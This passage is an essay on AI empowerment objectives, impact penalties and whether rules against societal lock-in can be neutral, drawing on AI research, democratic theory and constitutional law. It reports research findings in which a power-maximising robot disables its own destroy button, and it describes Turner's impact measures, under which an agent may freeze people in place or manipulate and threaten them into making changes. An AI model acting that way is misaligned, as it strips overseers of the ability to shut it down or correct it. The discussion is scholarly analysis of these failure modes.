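*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The method takes code written by people and finds the longest stretch that a language model can predict well enough. It trains the assistant to write such stretches and leave the less predictable design decisions to the programmer. It never tries to infer the programmer's goals. But a language model's predictions depend on what most people write, so a programmer with unusual goals may have to undo more of the assistant's code.

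In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham measure power by the goals a person can attain. They tested the approach in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from a green square. The robot didn't know that the person wanted to reach that square, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

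They develop the theory further in a later paper. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from axioms, such as that every possible goal counts alike, and derive this formula for one person's power:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

The sum runs over the person's possible goals, and C(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability, and the paper suggests setting it to 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in total, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

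Unlike a count of options, this formula allows for human error. People are more likely to pick the wrong option when there are more to choose from, so a robot using the formula would offer a large but limited menu. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In one example, the person makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, and the robot asks them to confirm an order once before obeying.

The list of goals raises the problem of the hundred and three futures again. If each future is a separate goal, a person who can choose any of the hundred tyrannies has 6.6 bits of power, and one who can choose any of the three democracies has 1.6. A robot maximising this quantity would close off the democracies rather than the tyrannies if it had to choose. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, which would at least tie it to a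 fact about people. They warn that a badly chosen list, or a model of the world with the wrong level of detail, could lead to wishful thinking. They call for independent attempts to break the approach.

They call ζ, the discount for delay and several other parameters that govern how the robot trades off power between people and over time "normative parameters". The axioms narrow the choice of these numbers, but the designers still have to choose them. The earlier paper adds that the robot's assumptions about habits and social norms are "semantically loaded", meaning that they depend on the significance of human behaviour as well as on how the world works.

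Neither paper tests the formula on real people, but the later one works out what it would imply for a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. The robot usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to use the button too often or to be much weaker without the robot's help. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end the help that gives people power. A person who wanted to get rid of the robot permanently could then no longer do so, even though that person would have more power than before according to the formula.

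## Who may make changes, and by what means?

A robot that disables its own destroy button decides for other people which changes they may make. Turner encountered this problem in 2018, before he proposed his own measure, while working on a formula that penalised an agent for any kind of change not on an approved list. If the agent is penalised for every such change, whoever makes it, it has a reason to stop people from changing things. This fault is called clinginess, and the agent that took the sushi off the belt had it. If the agent is penalised only for its own acts, it can get other people to make the changes it wants, which is called scapegoating. Turner suspected that fixing one fault causes the other.

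### The lamp and the vase

Turner began with a small forest fire in California. Someone might light it in plain view, persuade another person to light it, incite another person without meaning to, start a complicated chain of events that leads another person to light it, or set it off by a butterfly effect. Somewhere along this list, most people stop saying that the first person started the fire. Turner wasn't sure that responsibility really differed, because in every case the fire happens if that person acts and not otherwise. He suspected that people draw the line where they can no longer predict the results of their actions, which would not help a machine that predicted everything.

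His model has two players, a human and a machine with perfect foresight, and he looked for a comparison that would identify the effects the machine is responsible for.

In the simplest case, the machine chooses once between two buttons and then does nothing more. One button destroys a city and earns the machine a tiny reward, and the other does nothing. The machine compares the world where it presses the first button with the world where it does nothing, and is penalised for the difference. The comparison works here because the difference includes the whole ruined city.

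When both players act repeatedly, the human can respond to the machine. Suppose the machine turns on a lamp, and the human sees the light and decides to flood a field. The field would have stayed dry if the machine had done nothing, so the simple comparison counts the flood against the machine. Turner thought this ignored the human's right to change their mind. He instead compared what happened with an imagined case in which the machine does nothing but the human acts as if the lamp had come on. The field floods in both cases, so the flood no longer counts against the machine.

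This repair fails when the machine's actions affect what the human can do. Suppose the machine pushes a vase to the left and the human then breaks it, which they couldn't have done where it stood before. In the imagined world, the vase was never moved, so the human reaches for a vase that isn't there and it survives. The machine is therefore penalised for a breakage that the human chose.

In Turner's final version, at each turn the machine compares making its next move with stopping there, and is penalized for the effects that occur only if it moves. It is penalized for pushing the vase. By the time the human breaks it, the vase is on the left whether or not the machine moves again, so the method attributes the breakage to the human. Turner also had to exclude effects that never happen. Otherwise a machine that pushed a vase off a table and caught it would be penalized for a breakage, because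 the vase would have broken if the machine had stopped halfway.

| The machine compares its plan with | Who answers for the flooded field | Who answers for the broken vase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing nothing | machine | machine |
| Doing nothing, while the human acts as if the machine had carried out its plan | human | machine |
| Stopping one move earlier, at every turn | human | human |

The last version removes clinginess, but the machine is no longer penalized for what people do, so it can avoid the penalty for any change by getting a person to make it. It could threaten them or, if it could reach into their minds, control them more directly. Turner thought this reflected a continuum of impact measures rather than a mistake in his formulas. At one end, the machine is held responsible for everything and has a reason to stop people from acting. At the other, its designers assume that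 people are incorruptible. Better forecasts would not remove the problem, since he had already given the machine perfect foresight.

Krakovna doubted that the tradeoff was so strict. Holding people still is itself a large effect, so a machine held responsible for people's reactions might simply try not to influence them unduly, which would be welcome. She suggested that the real conflict might be between scapegoating and offsetting, in which an agent puts a rescued vase back on the belt, and that some combination of comparisons might avoid both. She also found a gap in Turner's formulation of the turn-by-turn version. A machine that put a vase on a moving belt might receive no penalty when the vase broke several turns later. Penalizing the placement would be right in a living room but wrong in a vase factory, where the belt carries the vase to the next stage of production.

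Turner answered that he had meant the comparison to continue indefinitely, which would catch the delayed breakage. But he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the machine a strong reason to offset. He sketched a rule that might prevent both freezing and manipulation by penalising every departure from the course events would have taken without the machine. By his own account, this "basically locks us into a particular world-history", which makes it a questionable model for a rule against lock-in. He added that if a machine did nothing, its builders would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another, so the world without the machine would be less quiet than people imagine.

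Turner concluded that a penalty based on the state of the world requires a value-laden tradeoff, which he hoped to avoid with AUP. AUP doesn't help an anti-lock-in rule, which has to protect other people's abilities rather than limit the agent's.

### At gunpoint

Turner ended his analysis by asking how to distinguish, without value judgements, a machine that forces a human at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something after which the human decides to break it. He had become slightly more pessimistic about finding a concise answer that avoided "difficult value judgments on what kinds of influence are acceptable". But he had worked on the problem only briefly, and he guessed that a solution might use something like the Shapley value.

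The Shapley value is a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. It averages what each contributor adds on joining over every order in which they could have joined. If the vase breaks only when the machine pushes it and the human then hits it, whoever joins second adds the whole breakage, so each gets half the blame. When the machine forces the human at gunpoint to break the vase, the vase also breaks only if the machine threatens and the human obeys, so each again gets half. At least in this simple form, the formula doesn't distinguish the two cases.

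A more promising test is whether refusing would leave someone worse off than if the proposal had never been made, which is true of a threat but not of an offer. Suppose the power company tells the valley town that it will close its factory unless the council approves the dam. This is a threat if the factory would have stayed open anyway, but an offer if the company was already leaving and will stay in return for the dam. An auditor with access to the company's plans could find out which it is without judging whether the dam should be built.

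Now suppose the company also runs the waterworks. It has unlawfully cut off the town's water for a month, and will restore it in return for votes. Refusing leaves the townspeople as they were, so by this test the company has made an offer. Most people would call it coercion, because the town is entitled to the water. One could compare the proposal with what the law requires instead of what was going to happen, which is still a factual standard. But in a country whose law let the company cut off anyone it liked, the same proposal would again be an offer. Calling it coercion there too requires a view about what people are owed regardless of the law.

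### Who must be able to make the change?

A town that appoints a guardian to keep its valley's future open has to choose a point on Turner's continuum. If the guardian is responsible for every lasting change in the valley, she will stop farmers from ploughing up the woods. If she is responsible only for what she signs, she can sell the land to a trust that she knows will sign a permanent covenant. An intermediate rule might hold her responsible for whatever she could reasonably have foreseen, but someone would have to decide how much foresight is reasonable.

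The town must also decide whose power to change things she is there to protect. Suppose it has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 want the dam, and the villages downstream have another 1,500, of whom 300 want it. The dam passes with 60 per cent if only the town votes, and fails with 36 per cent if everyone along the river does. A vote on who should vote doesn't settle the matter, because that vote needs an electorate too. If only the townspeople take part, the dam's supporters can keep the villagers out by 600 votes to 400, but if everyone along the river takes part, the villagers have enough votes to admit themselves. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan wrote about it in 1983 and Robert Goodin in 2007.

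One could give a vote to everyone the decision affects, but the voters must be chosen before the decision is made, and who is affected depends on what they decide. The villagers lose water if the dam is built and may notice nothing if it isn't. One could include everyone whom any possible proposal might affect, though this soon takes in most of the world and everyone not yet born. The vote could instead go to those who must obey the result. The covenant binds later councils, however, so many of the people who must obey it can't vote on it yet. Hydrologists and lawyers could draw up either list of voters fairly objectively, but choosing between the lists requires a view about what entitles a person to a say.

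Even if a list of who may make changes includes future people, they cannot speak for themselves, so someone has to represent them. Present voters would presumably choose that representative. Which people will exist may also depend on the decision, since a lake would draw different families to the town than farmland would.

A minority with a tenth of the votes may lose every time, in which case the majority can change the arrangement but the minority cannot. A veto would protect the minority from new arrangements, but would also let it keep old ones that the majority wants to end. Nor can everybody have the power to change the valley whenever they like. If one camp could fill the lake at will and the other could drain it, neither could make plans for the valley.

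Animals change valleys without any collective decision. A beaver can flood a meadow in a season, and the rule would have to specify whether this counts as exercising an option or as a natural event. The dam also takes options away from animals on the valley floor, such as hares. If their options count, people will have to decide which ones matter to each kind of animal.

The hardest cases are minds designed not to want change. If AI guardians who will never want to amend a constitution count among those able to amend it, their presence could make the constitution count as changeable. *AGI and Lock-in* avoids this ambiguity by defining lock-in through forecasts. If the guardians don't count, they are excluded because of what they want, and the same reasoning could exclude believers whose parents raised them to revere an unchanging law. Counting the guardians as voters is also dangerous, because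 anyone able to manufacture them could create enough to form a majority.

### The bystander in the corner

Agreeing on who should be able to make changes doesn't make "keep things changeable for them" a single goal, because one person's gain in control can be another's loss. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in simulated five-by-five grids. Each grid contained a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move boxes out of people's way or into it. The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user, then compared the bystander's empowerment beside this assistant with the bystander's empowerment beside one that acted at random. Empowerment here means how far the bystander's own moves determined the state of the grid three steps later.

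One version of the assistant maximised the user's empowerment. Another inferred the user's current goal and helped with that. For each of four levels of ability, the researchers generated 100 layouts and counted how often the bystander lost control:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
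| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to empower the user, and so less need to get in the bystander's way. The goal-inferring assistant probably froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximising assistant accounted for those movements when it calculated the user's prospects, so it had less reason to stop them.

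In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant didn't move the box, since the user never had a goal in that corner. The researchers count this as disempowerment by omission, because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the assistant took away the bystander's options or merely failed to provide any.

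The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the two people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the first assistant had disempowered the bystander, this one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward. The sum weighted both people equally, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". The percentages are weak evidence about real assistants, because the simulated worlds are tiny and the people in them never learn to resist. But weights are needed in a world of any size where two people want to use the same thing, such as a doorway.

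### Learning to love jazz

Even after the town has settled who votes, the power company can still win by changing what the voters want. Some ways of doing this seem acceptable and others don't. A rule that specified the acceptable ones without judging the resulting wants would be a considerable step towards neutrality.

*1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that people's values really change, rather than merely unfolding from something fixed at birth. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. People also keep meeting situations they have never thought about, and have to form new values to deal with them. Ammann therefore worries about AI systems that prevent legitimate changes in values as well as those that cause illegitimate ones.

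Ammann explains the difference with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until the music moves him. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her love it. Finley watches whatever a video platform recommends and becomes obsessed within a few weeks. All three end up with the same taste, so the difference between them must lie in how they acquired it. On Ammann's account, Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. Elsa's change is not legitimate, and Finley's falls somewhere in between.

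This lets us condemn the cult without an opinion about jazz. Whether Elsa could have walked out is also largely a factual question. But nobody fully controls how their own values form. Children don't choose their first language or their history lessons. Ammann regards self-determination as only a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. Somebody must decide how much control is enough. Using this test in an anti-lock-in rule also brings back the blanks the rule began with. If people must be able to change a thing by legitimate means, and a means is legitimate only if they could have turned back, the rule has to specify how late they could have turned back and what they would have lost by doing so.

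One commenter objected that some good changes can't be interrupted, like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping in the middle risks injury. Ammann conceded that the test would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a magic button that made everyone in the world peaceful, but would accept this loss because giving up legitimacy might lead to much worse. That may well be wise, but it ranks a fair process above immediate world peace, and someone living in a war zone might reasonably disagree.

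Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, doubt that we can identify bad changes without some idea of what counts as an improvement. They argue that methods which record only what people prefer, or what people write down as their values, do little to prevent harmful drift (changes in values that nobody chose), because preventing it "requires a stance on which values are 'better'". If preferences are all we record, the abolition of slavery looks like an arbitrary shift in taste. Economists have tried to correct for this by counting only the preferences people would have with full information, or by leaving out choices made under conditions such as addiction. But as Edelman and colleagues point out, the theory of preferences doesn't define "full information" or determine which conditions to exclude, so those decisions rely on judgements from outside the theory.

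One proposal is to find general ways to recognise an improvement from the point of view of the person or community concerned, rather than to list better values. A new value might correct an error or omission in an old one. For example, somebody torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first. Proponents compare this approach to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without choosing what they say.

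A grammar of this kind could be neutral between many ways of life, but it isn't free of value judgements, and Edelman and colleagues don't claim that it is. It also doesn't settle whether to consult the person before or after the change. Before joining the cult, Elsa would have called her change a corruption. Afterwards she might sincerely say that it corrected an omission, as Daniel would. Asking the earlier self would allow the old values to block every surprising change, including Daniel's if he had been a little more stubborn. Asking the later self would reward effective indoctrination. Edelman and colleagues could plausibly answer that Elsa's new value lacks good reasons, but then someone has to assess the reasons.

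### Process, accountability and transparency

AI companies now have to answer these questions in practice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the company's intended values and behaviour for its AI model, Claude, and is crucial to its training. *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, a blog post, quotes a passage telling Claude to resist "actions that would facilitate the illegitimate concentration of power", as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful demonstrators. The constitution's tests of legitimacy concern process, accountability and transparency, and Claude can apply them without knowing which party or policy ought to win.

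To apply such tests to the power company, investigators could check whether it won the council's vote by argument or bribery, whether anyone could later challenge the result, and whether it acted openly. They can establish much of this, but the tests can give conflicting results. A secret ballot gives up some transparency to protect voters from intimidation. A dictator who publishes every decree is open about them but answers to nobody, while a resistance movement under occupation has to meet in secret. Anyone applying the tests must decide which failures matter most, and their opinion of the dictator will probably influence that decision.

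The constitution's legitimacy is also in dispute. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports Shany's view that the constitution contributes to transparency and accountability, partly because it discloses awkward facts, such as that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over users', though he has reservations about how meaningful the transparency is. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warns against mistaking transparency for institutional legitimacy and argues that Anthropic plays down where the power to shape the model's behaviour lies.

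Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution, so it matters who must agree to revisions. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that the company should at least promise to consult Amanda Askell of Anthropic and the latest Claude model, and to announce publicly if it overrides either. Consulting Claude would give a say to the mind the changes affect most directly. But the current text helped form Claude's opinions, so a version that taught Claude to dislike revision would tend to stay in place.

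*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) would give the public a say through a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would receive three months of training and then choose three constitutions for AI models. Companies could ignore the choice, but some federal contracts would be open only to models that followed one of the three. Candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organisations and public petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. Random selection is about as even-handed between citizens' opinions as a procedure can be. But it doesn't solve the boundary problem, because people in other countries who use the same models couldn't be selected. A government centre would also influence the outcome, because it would screen the candidates for undue risks before the council chose.

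### Consent

If every change required everyone's consent, nobody would have to judge anyone else's reasons, but the rule would still favour whoever likes the valley as it is. Suppose the town's 1,000 adults must all agree before anything in the valley changes, and each has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a particular proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them agree is about one in 23,000, so almost everything would stay as it is. A rule that required unanimous consent to leave things alone would be just as even-handed on paper and would have the opposite effect.

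Consent to an action also may not extend to all its effects. Someone who takes an antidepressant accepts that it may change what they care about, and few people would call that change illegitimate. But if the drug unexpectedly brought on schizophrenia, the patient would have consented to taking it, not to that result. One could count only informed, uncoerced consent, but that requires a standard for how much information is enough, and Turner couldn't define coercion neutrally.

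A more workable standard is to allow changes made "by lawful means". The phrase contains no evaluative word, and lawyers can usually say what it covers. But a ruler who controls the legislature can make almost anything lawful, including a ban on opposition. The rule could avoid this by naming the procedures in force on the day the town adopts it. That standard would still be factual, but it would preserve whatever advantages those procedures already give. In the valley, only the town's existing electorate could vote, so the villagers downstream would have no vote on the rule or on anything decided under it.

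## Does preventing lock-in require locking something in?

A rule that protects today's procedures also preserves whatever advantages they give, but some procedures may deserve protection more than others. If people can discover and undo their mistakes, they can fix bad laws, governments and procedures. An anti-lock-in rule could therefore protect only the means of correcting mistakes and leave everything else open to change. This is probably the strongest candidate for a neutral rule.

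### The decision that cannot be taken back

The idea owes most to the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought it mattered less who rules than whether people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use his argument to defend democracy for the far future. They point out that voters don't have to know which policy is best, only notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. The losers accept the result because they expect to win another time, so every policy stays provisional. Goldstein and Salib think the argument will grow stronger, because policy-makers will face more uncertainty and a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad policy in place for far longer.

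The physicist David Deutsch asks whether the imperative "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" is the only moral imperative, from which all the others follow (quoted on Quotewise). Hall, in *Do not destroy the means of error correction*, traces the line to a dialogue between Socrates and the god Hermes in Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch starts from fallibilism, which Nautilus' *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013) defines as the view that people can be mistaken in anything they think or do. There are always many more ways of being wrong than right (Deutsch 2019), so anyone who relies on guesses needs a way to correct them. It would be surprising if all of morality followed from one prohibition, but an anti-lock-in rule doesn't require that.

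The Dutch jurist George van den Bergh had given a legal version of the argument in 1936, three years after the Nazis used an elected parliament to end German democracy. He asked whether a democracy may ban a party that seeks power only by winning votes. He answered that democracies are distinguished by their ability to correct themselves. A parliament can repeal a foolish tax, but if it abolishes democracy, it can't reverse that decision democratically. He concluded that a democracy may forbid that one decision. The legal philosopher Bastiaan Rijpkema revived the argument in a book published in Dutch in 2015 and later in English as *Militant Democracy*.

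On this view, the state may ban a party for planning to end elections, but not for planning to nationalise the farms. That is much closer to neutrality than a ban on "extremism". But somebody has to forecast which decisions are final, and the wording of a law may not help. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then the Nazis had banned every other party, and a parliament they controlled renewed it. Like Nagel's manufacturer with the guinea pigs, a court must decide which error is worse, banning a harmless party on suspicion or waiting for certainty and acting too late.

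The rule also permits some permanent losses. It would forbid the valley town's covenant, which takes a decision away from later councils, but it would allow the dam. After the valley floods, residents can still criticise the dam and vote out the councillors who approved it, but they can't get the old woods back. Capital punishment raises the same problem, since a court can clear an executed person's name but can't revive them. Extending the rule to every decision whose effects nobody can undo would turn it back into the rule against irreversible change, and somebody would have to say which losses count. The narrow rule avoids that question by excluding most losses, though it does forbid human extinction, which would leave nobody to correct anything.

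### Locked against lock-in

A permanent ban on lock-in is itself locked in, however it is drafted. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Suppose the yearly chance of falling into a permanent tyranny is one in a thousand. The society has a 37 per cent chance of avoiding tyranny for a thousand years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of avoiding it for ten thousand. To stay free for much longer, it must push the yearly chance close to zero, which locks in its freedom from tyranny.

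In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that a society may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox and compares it to Popper's paradox of tolerance, in which a tolerant society may have to suppress people who would destroy tolerance.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser disagrees with MacAskill's approach. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he observes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting value lock-in resulted from conquest, and concludes that it isn't a good idea to be "on team lock-in". He would rather look for institutions that prevent empires and sustain cultural diversity. Chinese philosophy was unusually varied during the Hundred Schools of Thought, in the Warring States period, when no empire ruled. Schliesser thinks diversity can have more peaceful sources too. A balance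 between rival powers needs no permanent clause, but it doesn't escape the paradox. If the balance were sure to last for ages, it would itself be locked in, and if it weren't, an empire would eventually replace it.

If something has to be locked in, Formation Research suggests a rule against ever banning criticism. It reasons that if people can criticise anything, there is always room to overhaul a regime. That seems too hopeful, because a ruler with loyal AI police could let people publish whatever they liked and ignore it. Criticism has brought down governments partly because soldiers and officials listened to it and stopped obeying.

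*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a broader institution, one that is stable against everything except "a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection". The valley town might appoint an AI guardian that would carry out any lawful vote about the valley and resist bribery, force and gradual neglect. The founders would have to decide which sources of change to endorse, and their list may also give the guardian conflicting instructions. If the town votes to abolish voting, the guardian must either obey that vote or protect later ones. Van den Bergh would have it protect the later votes, which means overruling the present voters.

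The guardian would also have to apply old words to new situations. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution could handle novel cases by starting a fresh copy of an AI with the original values. Asked what counts as a democratic vote, that copy would answer with the founders' ideas. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that an AI system's own operation can change what such words mean. For example, "consent" might at first mean a user's explicit approval. Once an assistant can build emotional rapport with users, they may approve things they would never have accepted otherwise, and the original definition doesn't settle whether that is consent. "Free criticism" could become just as unclear if machines wrote most of the criticism.

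Spizzirri objects to a rule only when the process it governs stops updating it. This distinction is useful, but it leaves the town with an awkward choice. The town can let later voters redefine voting, which would allow them to abolish it, or it can forbid this, which would leave no way to correct the founders' definition.

Goldstein and Salib face this choice when they discuss AI voters. AIs are cheap to produce, and their makers can shape their preferences, so under a rule of one AI, one vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election. Their suggested remedies include capping the share of votes that AIs can cast, limiting how fast AIs reproduce, and requiring makers to give new AIs basic liberal values. They add that many of these rules would probably have to be entrenched, so that an ordinary majority couldn't change them. Requiring liberal values would protect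 elections by deciding in advance what some of the voters believe, which is hard to reconcile with leaving every outcome open.

Their case for democracy also relies on permanence. They describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the poor threaten to revolt and the rich promise to share their wealth. The poor don't believe the promise, because the rich could break it once the threat passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible because a vote is hard to take away. Democracy can therefore keep policies provisional only if the right to vote is fairly secure.

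### Does the rule contradict itself?

A permanent rule that nothing may be permanent contradicts itself unless it makes an exception for itself, just as a notice can consistently forbid all other notices on a wall. Van den Bergh's rule makes such an exception, so it is selective rather than inconsistent.

The choice of this one exception still needs a reason, and Van den Bergh's is that it preserves the power to revoke everything else. That is a good reason, but accepting it means ranking that power above anything else people might want to make permanent. A second exception is also logically possible. An abolitionist might want one for the ban on slavery, and the resident who thinks the valley is a trust from the dead might want one for the valley.

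One could avoid an exception by letting people repeal the ban on lock-in like any other rule. The philosopher Peter Suber studied rules of this kind in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), where he considered whether a constitution's amendment clause can be used to amend itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross had argued that this would be a contradiction, because the new clause would get its authority from an old clause that it conflicts with. Suber replied that legal systems do it anyway, and that a change becomes law because people accept it as law, whether or not it is logically consistent.

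Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules. Under one of its starting rules, rule changes must never become completely impermissible. This rule against lock-in starts out as "immutable", but the players can vote unanimously to make it mutable and then repeal it.

A ban on permanent changes can delay lock-in even if people can repeal it. In an earlier example, the valley's dam had a 5 per cent chance of winning each yearly vote, and a 92 per cent chance of winning at least once in fifty years. Suppose its supporters must win two years running, first to repeal the ban and then to approve the dam. If the votes are independent, their chance of success within fifty years falls to about 11 per cent. It would be higher in practice, because a majority that wins one year is likely to win the next. Even with independent votes, the chance rises to about 91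 per cent over a thousand years. A repealable ban therefore only delays lock-in, though it avoids the paradox of a ban that people can't repeal, which may prevent lock-in but is itself locked in.

### What drafters have made permanent

When drafters of constitutions have had the chance to put something beyond amendment, they have often protected much more than the means of correction:

| Constitution | Protected from amendment |
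| --- | --- |
| Germany | human dignity, democracy, the rule of law, the "social" state, the division into federal states |
| Turkey | the republic, secularism, the official language, the flag, Ankara as the capital |
| United States | the import of slaves (until 1808), each state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents |

Germany's list comes from Article 79(3) of its Basic Law, adopted in 1949 with the Nazi period in mind. Elections and independent courts clearly help people correct mistakes, and federal states may as well, since they can try different policies and compare the results. The guarantees of dignity and the social state instead limit what a government may do, even if voters could reverse it at the next election.

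In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. It did so partly because killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground would treat the passengers as mere objects and so violate their dignity. Someone who thinks the state should save the larger number will regard the ruling as a mistake. But to the extent that the ruling rests on dignity, parliament can't reverse it even by amending the constitution.

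A defender of Article 79(3) could say that dignity is one of the means of correction, since people who fear torture don't criticise their government freely. That is a good argument for banning torture, but it doesn't explain the ruling on the hijacked plane. A more natural explanation is that the drafters thought some treatment of human beings was wrong, whatever later voters might think of it. Even this clause may not be permanent, because under Article 146 the Basic Law will cease to apply when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Lawyers disagree about whether the new one would have to keep the protected principles.

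The American clauses show that drafters can use the same device for very different ends. In 1861 Congress went further and proposed an amendment that would have barred any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the states ratified an amendment abolishing slavery instead. The 1861 proposal fails Van den Bergh's test because it would have taken a decision away from later voters. A clause making the abolition of slavery permanent would also fail, unless its defenders could show that slavery itself destroys the means of correction.

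### The referee

American lawyers have long argued about a rule similar to van den Bergh's. US courts can strike down laws passed by elected legislatures, which raises the question of whose values the judges are applying. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely argued that judges should mostly leave choices of values to elected politicians. He thought judges should instead keep the channels of political change open, for instance by protecting voting and free speech, and protect minorities whom legislators disregarded out of prejudice. He compared the judge to a referee, who steps in when a team gains an unfair advantage but not because the wrong team has scored.

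Tennessee fits Ely's argument well. Its legislature had not redrawn the state's electoral districts since 1901, although many people had moved to the cities. By 1962, when the Supreme Court ruled that courts could hear the complaint, 37 per cent of voters could elect 20 of the 33 state senators. The other voters had little hope of correcting this at the polls, because many of the legislators who needed to redraw the map owed their seats to it. A court could order a new map without taking a view on taxes or schools.

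Laurence Tribe replied in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980) that the American constitution openly protects particular values, for example by guaranteeing religious freedom and banning slavery. His more serious objection was that nobody can decide which processes to protect, or who is unfairly excluded from them, without relying on values. Even in Tennessee, a court that required districts of equal population would be assuming that representation belongs equally to persons rather than, say, to counties.

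Prejudice is even harder to identify without value judgements. Laws against burglary burden burglars, just as laws against gay sex burdened gay people. Legislators may have had little sympathy for either group, and supporters of both kinds of law could say they were acting on sincere moral disapproval. To call one law prejudiced and the other fair, a judge needs a view about whether the conduct is wrong, and can't get that view by checking that everybody could vote and speak.

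Ely's best defence is that he never claimed to do without values. He accepted that political participation is itself a value, but he distinguished between supervising how a majority reaches its decisions and declaring certain goods too important for any majority to touch. Judges are also relatively well placed to do the supervising, because federal judges don't stand for election and so don't share elected politicians' interest in keeping their rivals out.

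Ely applied this view quite consistently. Many laws that disadvantaged women dated from a time when women had little say in politics, and he thought courts could strike these down and send the question back to the legislature. If a legislature that women had helped elect then passed such a law again, he thought it should generally stand. That is about as neutral as a judge could be, but a fair process might be little comfort to a woman harmed by the new law.

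Tribe seems right that no list of channels is free of values, and Ely seems right that some lists need fewer contested values than others. "Legislators shouldn't be able to choose their own voters" will win wider agreement than any theory of the good life. But a list of the means of correction can easily include its author's politics. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* credits recent moral and material progress to liberal institutions, including free markets and secure property rights as well as free speech. A supporter of free markets might call private property a means of correction, since badly run firms go bankrupt and others can buy their machines, while a socialist might reply that private property is the mistake to be corrected.

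### What counts as a mistake?

Engineers use the term "error correction" for restoring corrupted data, which can have the opposite effect to what Deutsch has in mind. *AGI and Lock-in* explains that a computer can keep several copies of its data and go by the majority whenever they differ. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted at a given point, the majority will be wrong there about 0.03 per cent of the time, or about 0.001 per cent with five copies. The paper suggests that an institution could similarly protect its values by having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge each question separately and following the majority.

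An engineer treats any departure from the original as an error, whereas Deutsch allows that the original itself may be wrong. Suppose a slave-owning society had stored its values like this, and one system had concluded that slavery was wrong. The others would have outvoted it, and the institution would have gone on defending slavery. Perfect error correction in the engineer's sense could therefore destroy the means of correcting errors in Deutsch's sense. Someone has to define "error" before "protect error correction" can guide any decision.

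Deutsch does have a standard. Hackethal (2024), in *‘Deutsch Explains’ misquotes David Deutsch (4)*, reproduces a passage in which Deutsch says that progress can last only under certain moral values, which he considers objective and thinks people began to discover in the Enlightenment. If there are objective moral truths, whether something is a mistake can be as much a matter of fact in ethics as in astronomy. But many people dispute these values, so a defence of the rule that relied on them would not be neutral in justification. The Times Higher Education review of *The Beginning of Infinity* reports that Deutsch contrasts open societies such as Athens, where criticism flourished, with closed ones such as Sparta, which suppressed change. A Spartan might have disputed Deutsch's values and considered the changes in Athens to be mistakes.

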